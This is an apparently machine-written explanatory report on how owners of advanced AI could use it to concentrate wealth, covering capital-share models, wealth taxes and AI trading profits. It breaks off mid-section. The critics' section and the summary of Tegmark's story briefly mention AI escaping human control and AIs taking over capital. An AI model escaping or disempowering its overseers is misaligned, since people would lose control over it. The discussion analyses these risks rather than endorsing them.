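# How the owners of advanced AI might use it to raise and protect their own returns

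## The worry and the terms it needs

A few companies own the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and those companies are owned by their founders, employees and investors. A common concern is that these owners will use the systems to increase their own profit and control, so that existing wealth grows faster and becomes harder to challenge. Economists, science-fiction writers and the heads of AI companies have all expressed versions of this concern.

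The worry is that a few parties will own the strongest AI, use it to raise their own returns, and spend the earnings on more AI, other assets, and protection in the form of lawyers, lobbyists and friendly rules. They would then repeat the cycle from a stronger position. The difference in growth rates need not be dramatic for their share of wealth to rise quickly. A fortune that grows by 15% a year, in a country whose total wealth grows by 5%, doubles its share in under eight years.

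Probably the fullest statement of the worry is *Extreme power concentration*, from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. *Extreme power concentration* begins with the fact that large projects need many people, who have to think the work is at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. An owner with a big enough AI workforce would not have to persuade anyone. Owners may also keep the best systems to themselves, since companies already run some models that they do not release. Wealth might become harder to challenge as well as larger, because newcomers who overtake the rich often start with talent and little money, and that advantage shrinks if money can buy talent in the form of computing time.

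None of this has to happen, and 80,000 Hours lists ways the loop could break. Competition might keep strong models cheap and widely available. A leading developer's advantage might fade before it has much effect. Voters, and powerful people who stand to lose, might tax the gains or end that developer's lead.

Some of the people voicing the concern stand to gain from what they describe. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power is concentrating in the industry, and Fortune (2026) notes that an essay he published that January warned of personal fortunes "well into the trillions" and the political influence they would bring. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market in November, Noah Smith reported in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* (2026). According to Hoffman's *Pick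 your poison in the AI apocalypse* (2026), Vlad Tenev, who runs the share-trading app Robinhood, replied to Amodei's essay that economic concentration was a bigger worry than biological weapons or mass brainwashing. The two men disagree less about this than their exchange suggests, since Amodei's essay also warned about concentrated wealth.

### How it differs from rogue AI and from job loss

This report is about the harm AI could do by carrying out its owners' intentions, whereas much writing on AI risk is about systems that disobey the people in charge of them. In an interview with Julien Crockett (2025), *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang asked readers to imagine an AI that outperforms people and follows instructions exactly, and then to consider whether they would want ExxonMobil to have it. He added that an AI that ignored its instructions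 and did what was best for the world would not help, because no corporation would buy one.

Making AI obedient therefore does not resolve the concern, and may even be necessary for it to come true. 80,000 Hours points out that owners who distrust their systems would deploy them less and would hesitate to use them in a bid for power. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026), assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want. On that assumption, it puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, based on gut feeling and a simple model. Only about 8 of those percentage points come from routes led by the head of an AI company, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. But the forecast is about something much more extreme than a lasting rise in a few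 fortunes, and a government that would stop a coup might well leave very high profits alone.

Job loss overlaps more with the concern and is easily confused with it. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, wrote in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that AI had so far had no apparent impact on the job market, but that it could reduce labour income, increase inequality and erode the tax base. A few days earlier, according to the summary of The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026), she had warned that the technology risks tilting the economy toward capital and away from labour. Capital means everything productive other than human labour, such as factories, data centres and software, along with the money that buys it.

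Whether people lose work is a separate question from who owns the AI. If every citizen held an equal stake in the AI companies, machines could take over most jobs without making a few people much richer than the rest. And an owner whose AI trades shares or negotiates very well can grow richer than other people without anybody losing a job.

### Where the idea comes from

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about a secret group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, and its AI, Prometheus. In the version reprinted in the magazine Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*, Prometheus first writes programs that do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for such work. Each dollar the team spends on renting computers earns more than two, and customers pay within about eight hours,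 so the team's money doubles three times a day. The doubling continues until the team has taken most of the available tasks and is earning about a million dollars a day.

The Omegas then decide against investing in the stock market. New rules on derivatives limit what they can do, and although they expect to beat other investors, they expect to earn far more by selling products. They start a media company, which takes in over $100 million a day after three months. Next they start a string of technology firms, and their lawyers conceal the common ownership. They donate generously to local politicians. They also run news channels at a loss, win the public's trust, and later use the channels to promote tax cuts and a smaller state. Meanwhile, investment firms around the world find that their trading algorithms no longer work because someone keeps outsmarting them.

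Tegmark's story is a thought experiment, and its growth rates are invented. He also meant it partly as a story about control, and New Left Review's review of the book notes that he insists Prometheus would eventually escape. The team's reasoning about where a very capable AI earns most is the useful part for the question of returns, and it leads them away from trading.

Two years later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described something similar as a plan. According to Brian Merchant's report for the AI Now Institute, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman at a live event in the spring of 2019 how OpenAI was going to make money. He answered that nobody at OpenAI had any idea, but that the company had made "a soft promise to investors" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman said they could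 laugh but he believed it. OpenAI had set up what it called a "capped-profit" company to take such investors, which limited their returns.

The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine quoted the exchange at length in *OpenAI Has a Business Plan* (2025). In a later column, *OpenAI Will Own Some Users* (2025), he summarized it in three steps: build a superintelligence, ask it how to make money, and do that. His shorter version was "We will create God and then ask it for money." By then OpenAI was reportedly moving into advertising, shopping links and pornography, and Levine joked that this was just what a language model trained on the internet would suggest.

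The remark shows what OpenAI's leadership was willing to tell investors in 2019, when the company had no revenue. It is weak evidence about what came next, because OpenAI went on to earn its money conventionally, by selling software and access to its models. Merchant thinks Altman was sincere, but also argues that the story of a machine that could work out how to make money helped OpenAI attract investment before it had a product.

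Chiang's version of the worry does not depend on superintelligence. In a 2023 essay for *The New Yorker*, he compared AI to a management consultancy, which executives hire to cut costs for the benefit of capital. According to TIME's summary, he argues that AI threatens to widen inequality, weaken workers and entrench a technology oligarchy unless the structure of the economy changes. He asked what greater efficiency is for if the savings end up only in "shareholders' bank accounts". He has long doubted that AI will improve itself without limit, and Kristian Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes an earlier essay in which Chiang argued against that idea. The concern therefore has a strong form, Tegmark's and Altman's, in which a single system outthinks everyone, and a modest form, in which fairly ordinary software keeps moving income from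 one group to another. Evidence against the strong form may not count against the modest one.

### Four routes from AI to returns

An owner could use AI to earn higher or safer returns in at least four ways: by investing better, by bargaining and setting prices better, by collecting a larger share of national income as AI replaces labour, and by gaining political influence. Each leaves different evidence and has some terms of its own.

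Investing is the most direct way for an owner to raise returns with AI. If an AI predicts prices better than other investors do, its owner can trade on the predictions without needing customers or products. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, has suggested that unusual trading profits would be the first visible sign of a transformative system. But large profits also have several ordinary causes.

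One of them is a rising market. Suppose a saver buys an index fund, which holds a small piece of every large company. If the market goes up 10%, so does the fund. That return is called beta. It comes only from exposure to the market as a whole and takes no skill.

Alpha is the return left after subtracting what the risks taken would normally have paid. For market risk the sum is

alpha = return − [safe rate + b × (market return − safe rate)]

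where b measures how strongly the investment tends to move with the market. Say a neighbour picks shares that typically move one and a half times as much as the market, in a year when the market returns 14% and a savings account pays 4%. The exposure alone should have paid 4 + 1.5 × 10 = 19%. If the shares returned 21%, the neighbour's alpha is 2 percentage points (though the neighbour will probably mention the 21%). Other risks have a going rate too. A fund full of chip makers can double in an AI boom without any alpha, if chip makers in general doubled.

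Leverage means investing with borrowed money, which multiplies both gains and losses. If a family buys a $500,000 house with $100,000 of its own money and the price rises by 10%, the family gains $50,000, or 50% on its money before interest. A 10% fall in the price would wipe out half of its deposit.

Analysts compare investors who take different amounts of risk using the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility, or the typical size of its swings. Two investors might each average 10% a year while a savings account pays 4%. If one's results usually land within about 6 points of the average and the other's within about 24, their Sharpe ratios are 1 and 0.25. Borrowing at the risk-free rate to invest more increases the extra return and the swings in the same proportion, so the ratio doesn't change. An AI that earned small but very steady gains could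 therefore make its owner rich, provided someone would lend against them.

The ratio also gives a rough idea of how long it takes to tell skill from luck. The ratio times the square root of the number of years is how many standard errors the average gain is above zero. Statisticians commonly ask for about two, which takes 16 years at a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and one year at a ratio of 2. Even then, among thousands of funds, some will reach that threshold by chance.

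Bargaining and pricing work through ordinary business. A company's AI might negotiate with suppliers and job applicants, or work out the most that each customer will pay, and gain a little on every deal. Much of that gain would be economic rent, which is income above what is needed to keep a resource in use. For example, if the only kiosk inside a stadium sells water for $5 but would stay open even if it could charge only $2, then $3 of the price of each bottle is rent. A second kiosk would soon shrink that rent. Competition would also shrink the profits from a scarce AI model, so how long they last depends largely on how quickly rivals catch up.

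The third route works across the whole economy, and owners can benefit from it without outwitting anyone. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. For example, if a café earns $1,000 a day after paying for ingredients, and the staff get $600 while the owner of the premises and machines gets $400, the capital share is 40%. If better machines then raise earnings to $1,600 and wages to $640, the staff are better off, but the capital share rises to 60%. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel have argued that inequality would keep growing once AI can replace labour altogether. How far a rising capital share concentrates wealth depends on who holds the capital. If a pension fund owns shares in the café, for instance, some of that 60% goes to retired waiters.

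Political influence mostly protects an owner's existing returns. Owners can fund candidates and lobby against taxes and regulation. If 80,000 Hours is right about where the technology is heading, they could also use AI to tailor their lobbying to each legislator. Its guide also describes a slower and possibly more important effect. Governments have a financial reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated people work more productively and pay more tax. A government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have a weaker financial reason to do so, even if it still held elections.

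## Economic models of wealth when AI can replace labour

The owner of a fortune can make it grow without any special skill by reinvesting what it earns. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that rich people save more and earn higher returns than poor people, so inequality tends to widen over the generations until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Many economists rejected his account of history. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, say they think the critics were right about the past but that Piketty will probably be right about the future.

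Trammell and Patel think full automation would change this. By full automation they mean that machines are plentiful and can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still have jobs, and even high wages, but production would not need their work. They make no claim about when this will happen.

### Why accumulation has limited itself

Until now capital has needed workers. A carpenter gets a lot of use out of one hammer but very little out of a third, so when rich people save more and buy more hammers, each hammer earns less. Workers become relatively scarce and can ask for higher wages. Trammell and Patel compare owners of capital to owners of oases in a desert. Any one of them can earn more by digging another oasis, but if they all keep digging until water is abundant, its price falls faster than the supply grows. Their combined income then drops, and everyone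 else gets cheaper water.

Most of the historical evidence is consistent with this. The capital share in rich countries has moved between about 20% and 40%, though it has risen recently, while the amount of capital has grown enormously. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares. Trammell and Patel also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Inventors also mostly look for ways to save labour, which would make little sense if labour were easy to replace.

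Piketty's main evidence on the other side came from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when both had unusually little capital. Capital's share of income fell, although scarcity should have raised it. But both countries regulated capital heavily at the time, and the economist Matthew Rognlie found that the pattern reversed when he left out housing and corrected for depreciation and prices.

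If robots can swing hammers, an owner who doubles the number of both roughly doubles output, so adding capital no longer lowers its return much. Trammell and Patel conclude that the share of income going to the robots' owners would rise towards 100%.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour, determines which of these two situations an economy is in. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) gives an example in which wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 5% more, it is 0.5.

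Economists often describe production with a formula in which this number stays constant:

Y = [a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, σ is the elasticity and a is the weight on capital. If firms compete, they pay for each unit of capital what it adds to output, which is a·K^(r−1)·Y^(1−r). Multiplying by K gives the total income of capital owners, a·K^r·Y^(1−r). The same steps give (1 − a)·L^r·Y^(1−r) for workers. Dividing one by the other leaves

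capital income / labour income = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^r

Adding capital raises the capital share if σ is above 1 (so r is positive), lowers it if σ is below 1 (so r is negative), and leaves it unchanged if σ is exactly 1.

Take an economy that produces 100, of which 35 goes to owners of capital and 65 to workers. The ratio between them is about 0.54. Now multiply the capital by ten and keep the number of workers and the technology the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, so the ratio falls to about 0.054 and the capital share to about 5%. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, so the ratio rises by the square root of ten, to about 1.7, and the capital share reaches about 63%. The incomes, rounded, come out like this:

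| | Output | Capital owners | Workers | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 35 | 65 | 35% |
| Ten times the capital, elasticity 0.5 | 146 | 7 | 139 | 5% |
| Ten times the capital, elasticity 1 | 224 | 78 | 146 | 35% |
| Ten times the capital, elasticity 2 | 309 | 194 | 114 | 63% |

With ten times as much capital, the owners earn about a fifth of their old income if the elasticity is low, and more than five times their old income if it is 2. Workers gain in every row, but with an elasticity of 2 they gain less than the owners.

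### How far the capital share could rise

Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will push the elasticity above 1 and that the capital share will then rise, but he objects to the further claim that the share will approach 100%. If workers remain somewhat useful, that would require capital to grow faster than labour forever, and people keep adding capital only while it earns enough. The return has to cover depreciation (the value that machines lose each year) plus what savers want for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3–5%.

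The example above shows how the process could stop. Suppose the elasticity is 2 and capital initially earns 12% a year before depreciation. As capital accumulates, its return falls towards 4.2% but never goes below it. If machines lose 4% of their value a year and savers want another 4%, nobody has a reason to add capital once the return falls to 8%. By then there is about four times as much capital as at the start, and the capital share is a little over half. Better technology would let accumulation go further, but it would also make old machines obsolete sooner. Albrecht thinks 30% a year is a plausible rate of depreciation for the most advanced AI hardware. If savers wanted another 3%, accumulation could continue without end only if such hardware earned more than 33% a year, however much of it already existed.

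In *Dos Capital*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Albrecht's criticism misses the point. Trammell and Patel are describing a world in which machines have already replaced labour, he argues, so it makes little sense to ask how well they substitute for it. He is right about the end state, but Albrecht's criticism is mostly about the decades before it. The dispute also matters less for owners' returns than it seems to, because a capital share that rose from 35% to 70% and stopped there would still double the owners' part of national income.

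People might also keep paying for human work because a human does it. Ben Thompson expects this in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He points out that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81% in 1810 to about 1% two centuries later, and that people moved into kinds of work nobody had imagined. For example, both Thompson and Patel earn money from professional podcasting.

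Trammell took this possibility seriously enough to write a second essay about it. In an example from Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, a person's satisfaction is

u = 10·(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K now stands for the goods that machines provide and L for human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1. Even so, the labour share eventually rises towards 100%, because machines multiply and the number of people does not. Someone with a warehouse full of everything would rather have a concert ticket than a second warehouse. If each person receives one unit of human services, these take about 9% of spending when there is one unit of machine-made goods per person, about 52% when there are five and about 99% when there are ten.

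Trammell still expects the labour share to fall in the long run. Beaches, raw materials and patented products will stay scarce, as well as human services. Some people will never have enough of certain things capital can buy, such as extra years of life. Human services also take up time. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi would not take one with a driver even if it were free. People do some kinds of spending mainly to outspend each other, so demand can stay high however much is available. Trammell's examples include lawyers, marketing, cybersecurity and military equipment, several of which an owner would buy to protect a fortune.

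Human services also start from a small share of the economy. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US output, and wages in the sector make up less than 0.6%. Trammell adds that a few star performers could keep the labour share up while typical wages shrank relative to the economy. In that case Thompson would be right about demand, but most people would still need income from something other than work to keep up with the owners.

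### Who would own the capital

A higher capital share concentrates income only if few people own the capital. The usual measure of concentration is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everybody held the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the Gini for income to about 0.75.

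But people hold different mixes of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes, and ordinary houses don't help build robots or run data centres. Companies would gain much more value, but few people own much of them. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% own 39%, and the bottom half own 1%. These figures would imply a Gini coefficient of 0.9 for share ownership if everyone within each group owned the same amount. Because ownership is also unequal within each group, Trammell and Patel conclude that the true figure is well over 0.9.

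Another objection is that "capital" is too broad a word. Once AI makes skilled work cheap, value will move to whatever is still scarce, and today's owners of capital may not own it. Trammell and Patel note that the people who profited most from railways were mostly those who shipped goods on them, and the owners of AI companies could be in the same position as the railway owners. The new bottlenecks might be chip factories, power stations or land. These also have owners, so the objection gives more reason to doubt that the current leaders in AI will stay the richest than to expect wealth to spread. Many poor countries have natural resources, but these currently bring in only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own a large part of those in developing countries.

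Inequality could eventually stop growing after automation. Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income would settle at perhaps 0.95 if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return and avoided large losses. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality would keep rising if the rich saved a larger fraction of their income or earned higher returns, and historically they have done both.

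Small differences in returns and spending can make equal fortunes very unequal over time. A million dollars that earns 7% a year becomes about $29 million after 50 years, while a million that earns 5% becomes about $11 million. If the second owner also spends two-fifths of each year's return, that fortune grows by only 3% a year and reaches about $4.4 million, which leaves the first owner nearly seven times as rich. Today, someone with no savings can still get ahead by earning a good wage and saving some of it. That would be much harder after full automation, because wages would be a tiny part of total income.

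Owners can also fall behind by taking too much or too little risk. Consider an investment that either gains 60% or loses 40% each year, with equal chances. On average it gains 10%, but an investor who puts everything in and has one good year and one bad year ends up with 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 of the original money. An investor who puts in about 42% of their wealth each year and keeps the rest in cash grows it by about 2% a year in the long run. That fraction comes from the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves equally and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly by this rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

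### Why large fortunes earn more

The simplest reason larger investors can earn higher returns is that some costs do not depend on how much a person invests. Hiring an expert for $50,000 to examine a company would use up half of a $100,000 investment, but only 0.05% of a $100 million one. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

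Access to private companies is probably more important. A large part of each year's growth comes from young companies that expand fast, often by taking customers from older ones. Most of them are private then, so the gains go to founders, early employees and a few large investors. Trammell and Patel calculate that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They link the increase to the growing importance of ideas and software. Outsiders struggle to value these assets, and firms prefer not to describe them in public, but large investors can pay to examine them closely.

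The barrier is not complete, since banks lend ordinary people's savings to private firms, and public companies can own parts of private ones, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. Private firms also go public, though typically after their years of fastest growth. Trammell and Patel suspect that listings could become rarer in a very unequal world, because a company gains little from selling shares to the general public if the public has little money.

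Private companies also allow new people to become rich, because a founder with a good idea can become richer than an heir. Trammell and Patel expect this to end once AI systems start the companies, since an heir could then own the AI system that acts as the entrepreneur.

The effect of cheap AI advice on the gap is less clear. It would remove some fixed costs. If an AI can do the $50,000 examination for $50, the small investor can afford it too. AI might also make it easier to value a company's software, or to pool thousands of small accounts into one large investor. But the larger investor can always buy more advice. If another $1 million of computing time adds a tenth of a percentage point to returns, it is worth buying for an investor with $10 billion, who gains $10 million, but not for one with $100,000, who would gain $100. The gap therefore narrows only if the advice ordinary savers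 can afford is nearly as good as more expensive advice.

Trammell and Patel think that two people who spend the same amount on advice will eventually get equally good advice, although a trading firm with years of private knowledge might do better for a while. They describe the outcome as a race between financial technology and the trend towards private ownership, and doubt that the gap between investors will close completely. That seems right, because good advice does not help someone invest in a private company that won't accept their money. Better trading also cannot raise everyone's returns at once, since one investor can beat the market only if another does worse.

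### Whether the starting distribution would last

The idea that AI could preserve a distribution of wealth is older than Trammell and Patel's essay. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano started from a deliberately crude model, in which someone who controls 1% of the world's resources and reinvests everything controls 1% forever. He then explained why history has been very different. Someone with 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of its income, because most income goes to wages. Governments tax that income. The owner eventually dies and leaves the money to people with other priorities, and no generation can decide what the next one will value.

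Christiano thought machines as capable as people could weaken all of these limits. An owner of 1% of the capital would also own about 1% of the machine workforce, and so collect income that used to go to workers as wages. The owner could build machines that share his or her aims, and appoint one as a manager that never has to retire. Taxation might also change if machines gained political rights and voted for their makers' interests. He considered all this plausible but "very far from certain". He also worried that machines with aims of their own might take a large part of the wealth.

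*Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, a December 2024 essay by L Rudolf L, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, makes a related argument. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.) The blogger Scott Alexander summarized and answered it in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. In L Rudolf L's account, AI takes over all work, including starting companies, so nobody can rise by talent. Everyone has about equally good AI advisers and earns the same return. The economy may grow very fast, but each person's share of it stays about the same. This forecast is milder than Trammell and Patel's, in which the shares grow steadily more unequal.

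Like 80,000 Hours, he expects governments to have less reason to invest in their citizens once AI does the work. Citizens would also lose the bargaining power that educated workers have used to demand a share of prosperity, and whoever holds power would become harder to remove. The best outcome he describes is "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", where everyone lives well from a common source of wealth but hardly anyone can change their position.

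Alexander thinks it fairly likely that governments will prevent this. The state might control the strongest AI systems, or power might be divided among so many companies that none could overthrow the government. Voters who tolerate billionaires because the economy needs them might also be less patient with immortal billionaires who do nothing. In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he adds that rule by a few rich owners is a narrow possibility between human extinction and plenty for all. He thinks people would be fine even under such rule, because some owners would give money away. His example is Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has pledged 10% of his wealth. Such gifts may well be enough to prevent poverty, but they don't refute L Rudolf L's argument, since people who live on gifts can't make the owners keep giving.

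Trammell and Patel also suggest that voters might keep some power even if nobody needs their work, because they might still be able to do enough damage, for example with engineered viruses, to force the rich to share decisions with them. The researcher Jan Kulveit replied in a comment under the essay that such weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. He added that if the threat did work, governments would have a reason to keep their populations small and closely guarded. He also listed other sources of power that people could lose along with their jobs. Governments now depend on human officials and soldiers and have to worry about revolts, and AI could reduce that dependence and the risk of revolt at about the same time.

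Several critics reject the whole argument because it assumes that present institutions will survive. Mowshowitz lists Trammell and Patel's assumptions, including that people stay in control of AI, that people rather than AIs own the capital, and that courts enforce property claims of any size. He says the conclusion follows from these assumptions by basic arithmetic, but he does not believe them. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared relying on human property law against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. In his Stratechery essay, Thompson also finds it odd that such capable machines would obey the property laws of 2025. *On Owning Galaxies* attributes the idea that AI shares will one day buy galaxies to a lack of imagination.

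Drawing on the essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Kulveit also argued that rapid change keeps creating new kinds of capital, which AIs will understand better than people do. A human investor who buys a bit of everything would then miss the best opportunities, and the human share of all capital could shrink towards zero without anybody breaking a law.

These objections are serious for forecasts about the distant future. If AI escapes human control, its owners lose their fortunes along with everyone else, and that loss of control is a worse problem than how owners use AI. But the objections are much weaker against shorter-term forecasts, because ownership of shares and data centres is secure today, and AI does not have to replace all labour for the elasticity to rise above 1 or for large investors to earn more than small ones.

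### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel propose a worldwide tax on capital that rises steeply with wealth. They call it essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme after full automation. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidize small ones. They reason that taxing inheritances discourages saving less than taxing wealth people plan to spend themselves, because people care less about what they leave behind. They admit that a capital tax would slow growth more after full automation than it does now, because growth would then depend on saving.

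The tax has to be global because capital can move to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor puts all new money in the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. At 100%, a rate that might be possible with robots building robots, this takes less than a year. Small tax havens are easy to punish now because they have few workers and therefore small economies, but a haven with many robots might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

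Albrecht argues that the tax would hurt workers for as long as there are workers. If savers insist on earning 4% after tax and the government takes 20% of the return, a machine has to earn 5% before tax to be worth building, so machines that would have earned 4.5% don't get built. Workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages, while savers still get their 4%. A worldwide tax would stop capital from moving to another country, but people could still avoid it by saving less. Albrecht sees a contradiction between the forecast and the tax, because the forecast depends on capital that grows quickly wherever it earns a good return, and that kind of capital is the hardest to tax.

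His argument is sound if supply really is that flexible, but it is about wages rather than inequality. The government could give the revenue to the workers, and Mowshowitz points out that such transfers can reduce inequality. He adds that a small tax would be enough to keep everyone comfortable in the very rich world that Trammell and Patel imagine. Whether a small tax is enough overall depends on what the tax is for. Mowshowitz would happily live on a thousand times his present wealth while somebody else owned a galaxy, but he worries that the rich will use their money to gain political power.

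People who disagree on this question also favour different taxes. The economist Tom Holden, whom Mowshowitz cites, thinks consumption is what matters and would tax that instead. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat tax on consumption, paid back in equal amounts to everyone, would not discourage saving. But it would do nothing to stop capital from ending up with a few owners. Taxing land and other natural resources would not drive capital abroad, but it could raise only about 5% of national income unless resources come to earn a larger share. Trammell and Patel also suggest helping small investors pool their money, making it easier for companies to go public, and requiring the very rich to spend a minimum amount each year.

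All these measures need a government that can impose them. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts, because there will be less need to reward hard work. Mowshowitz doubts that voters will still be in charge once neither the economy nor the army depends on them. If he and Albrecht are both right, workers can most easily pass a capital tax when it would reduce their wages the most. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests leaving the tax to a later government and making sure that government is democratic. He would begin by checking whether companies instruct their AI systems to obey the company or the state when the two conflict.

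## The argument that trading profits would be the first sign

A rising capital share would take years to show up in national accounts. An AI that could outguess other investors would pay its owner much sooner, and Ethan Mollick has suggested twice that a superhuman system would show up first in trading. In September 2024 he wrote that traders would be the first to notice, because a firm nobody had heard of would start winning against all their strategies. In March 2026, according to Nikulina's *Financial markets offer fastest profits for superhuman AI, Ethan Mollick notes*, he expected whoever built such a system to keep it undisclosed for as long as possible. "Beats charging for API access," he added, as quoted in gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026). AI companies sell API access to customers who want their own software to use the companies' models.

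Mollick's two posts partly conflict. A lab that wanted to keep its AI secret would try not to beat everybody at once, so the more closely it followed the second post, the less traders would see of what he described in the first.

His argument holds only if markets pay quickly, a trader can do without customers, secrecy is both valuable and possible, and trading earns more than selling the AI.

### Speed, customers and secrecy

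Trading profits do arrive quickly. A trader can buy a share in the morning, sell it in the afternoon and have the money the next day, while a software company may spend months persuading one large customer to sign a contract.

A trader needs no customers but does need somebody on the other side of every trade, and a lender if it wants leverage. Some trading also needs expensive equipment. *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (Simonian, 2026), a report for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, notes that a handful of firms dominate high-frequency trading. The cost of fast networks, computers placed next to the exchange's own, and systems for controlling risk keeps others out. Intelligence is no substitute for these, or for information that companies keep private. A lab would find it easier to start with slower trading, based on reading public documents better than other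 people do.

Secrecy clearly helps a trader, because an edge shrinks when others copy it. Simonian describes the decay with a formula:

remaining alpha = starting alpha × e^(−λt) × (1 − adoption)

Here t is time in years, λ is how fast the market learns the pattern anyway, and adoption measures, from 0 to 1, how much money is traded using similar methods. If an edge starts at 10% a year, λ is 0.5 and adoption reaches 0.4, about 3.6% is left after one year. The formula is an assumption, not an estimate from market data, but few traders would dispute that an edge shrinks over time and as more money is traded using similar methods.

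A whole AI system is harder to keep secret than a trading strategy. Labs raise money for computers by showing investors what their models can do, and their employees move to rivals. But companies already run some models they do not release, and a lab could sell last year's model while trading with this year's. This plan seems more realistic than the one in Mollick's post because the lab could keep its ordinary income.

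### Why markets leave some profit to find

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that market prices cannot reflect all available information if research costs money. If they did, nobody could earn anything by doing research, so people would stop finding the information and trading on it, which is how it gets into prices. Markets therefore settle where prices are wrong by just enough to pay for the research. So it is not quite right to object, as many do, that even a brilliant AI would find nothing to buy cheaply because prices already contain everything investors know.

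Suppose it costs $1 million a year to study a certain company properly, and investors who do so earn about $1 million a year from those who don't. If they earned more, others would start studying the company and compete away the extra profit. Now suppose one firm has an AI that does the same work for $10,000. It can make the same trades and keep $990,000. Once everybody has such an AI, competition pushes the trading profit down towards $10,000, and the price becomes more accurate. The AI's owner therefore earns a rent only until its competitors catch up.

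A much better AI could also find things that no amount of human research would have found, and Grossman and Stiglitz's argument doesn't limit the profit from those discoveries. It does suggest that the profit depends on how far the best AI is ahead of the second best. When several labs release models of similar strength within weeks of one another, that lead may be small.

Simonian doubts that cheap research will make prices more accurate. An investor who tests 10,000 possible trading signals at the usual 5% significance level will find about 500 that look predictive purely by chance. If many investors search the same data with similar models, they may find the same false patterns, and their buying can make these patterns look real for a while. Checking research then becomes more expensive than producing it. Checking is especially hard with language models, since the developer may replace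 a model before a trader has enough results to judge it. These problems would leave more mispricing for a superior AI to exploit, but they would also produce many strategies that look excellent for a year or two.

### Why size stops the growth

Stories about AI and trading often assume that profits compound. If $1 million grows by 2% every trading day, it becomes about $147 million after one year of 252 trading days, $21.6 billion after two and more than $3 trillion after three. By then the owner would have to make over $60 billion a day to keep up that rate. In the fourth year the account would exceed the value of all the shares in the world.

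Long before that, the trader's own orders would move prices. Buying pushes a price up, so the last shares cost more than the first. A common rule of thumb says that the cost grows with the square root of the order:

price impact ≈ daily volatility × √(order ÷ daily trading volume)

Take a share that typically moves 2% a day and has $100 million of trading a day. An AI correctly works out that it is 1% too cheap. If the average cost of buying follows the rule, and selling later costs nothing, the profit on one trade depends on the size of the order as follows:

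| Order | Price impact | Profit if the share is 1% too cheap | Profit if it is 2% too cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.20% | $8,000 | $18,000 |
| $11 million | 0.66% | $37,000 | $147,000 |
| $25 million | 1.00% | $0 | $250,000 |
| $44 million | 1.33% | −$144,000 | $296,000 |

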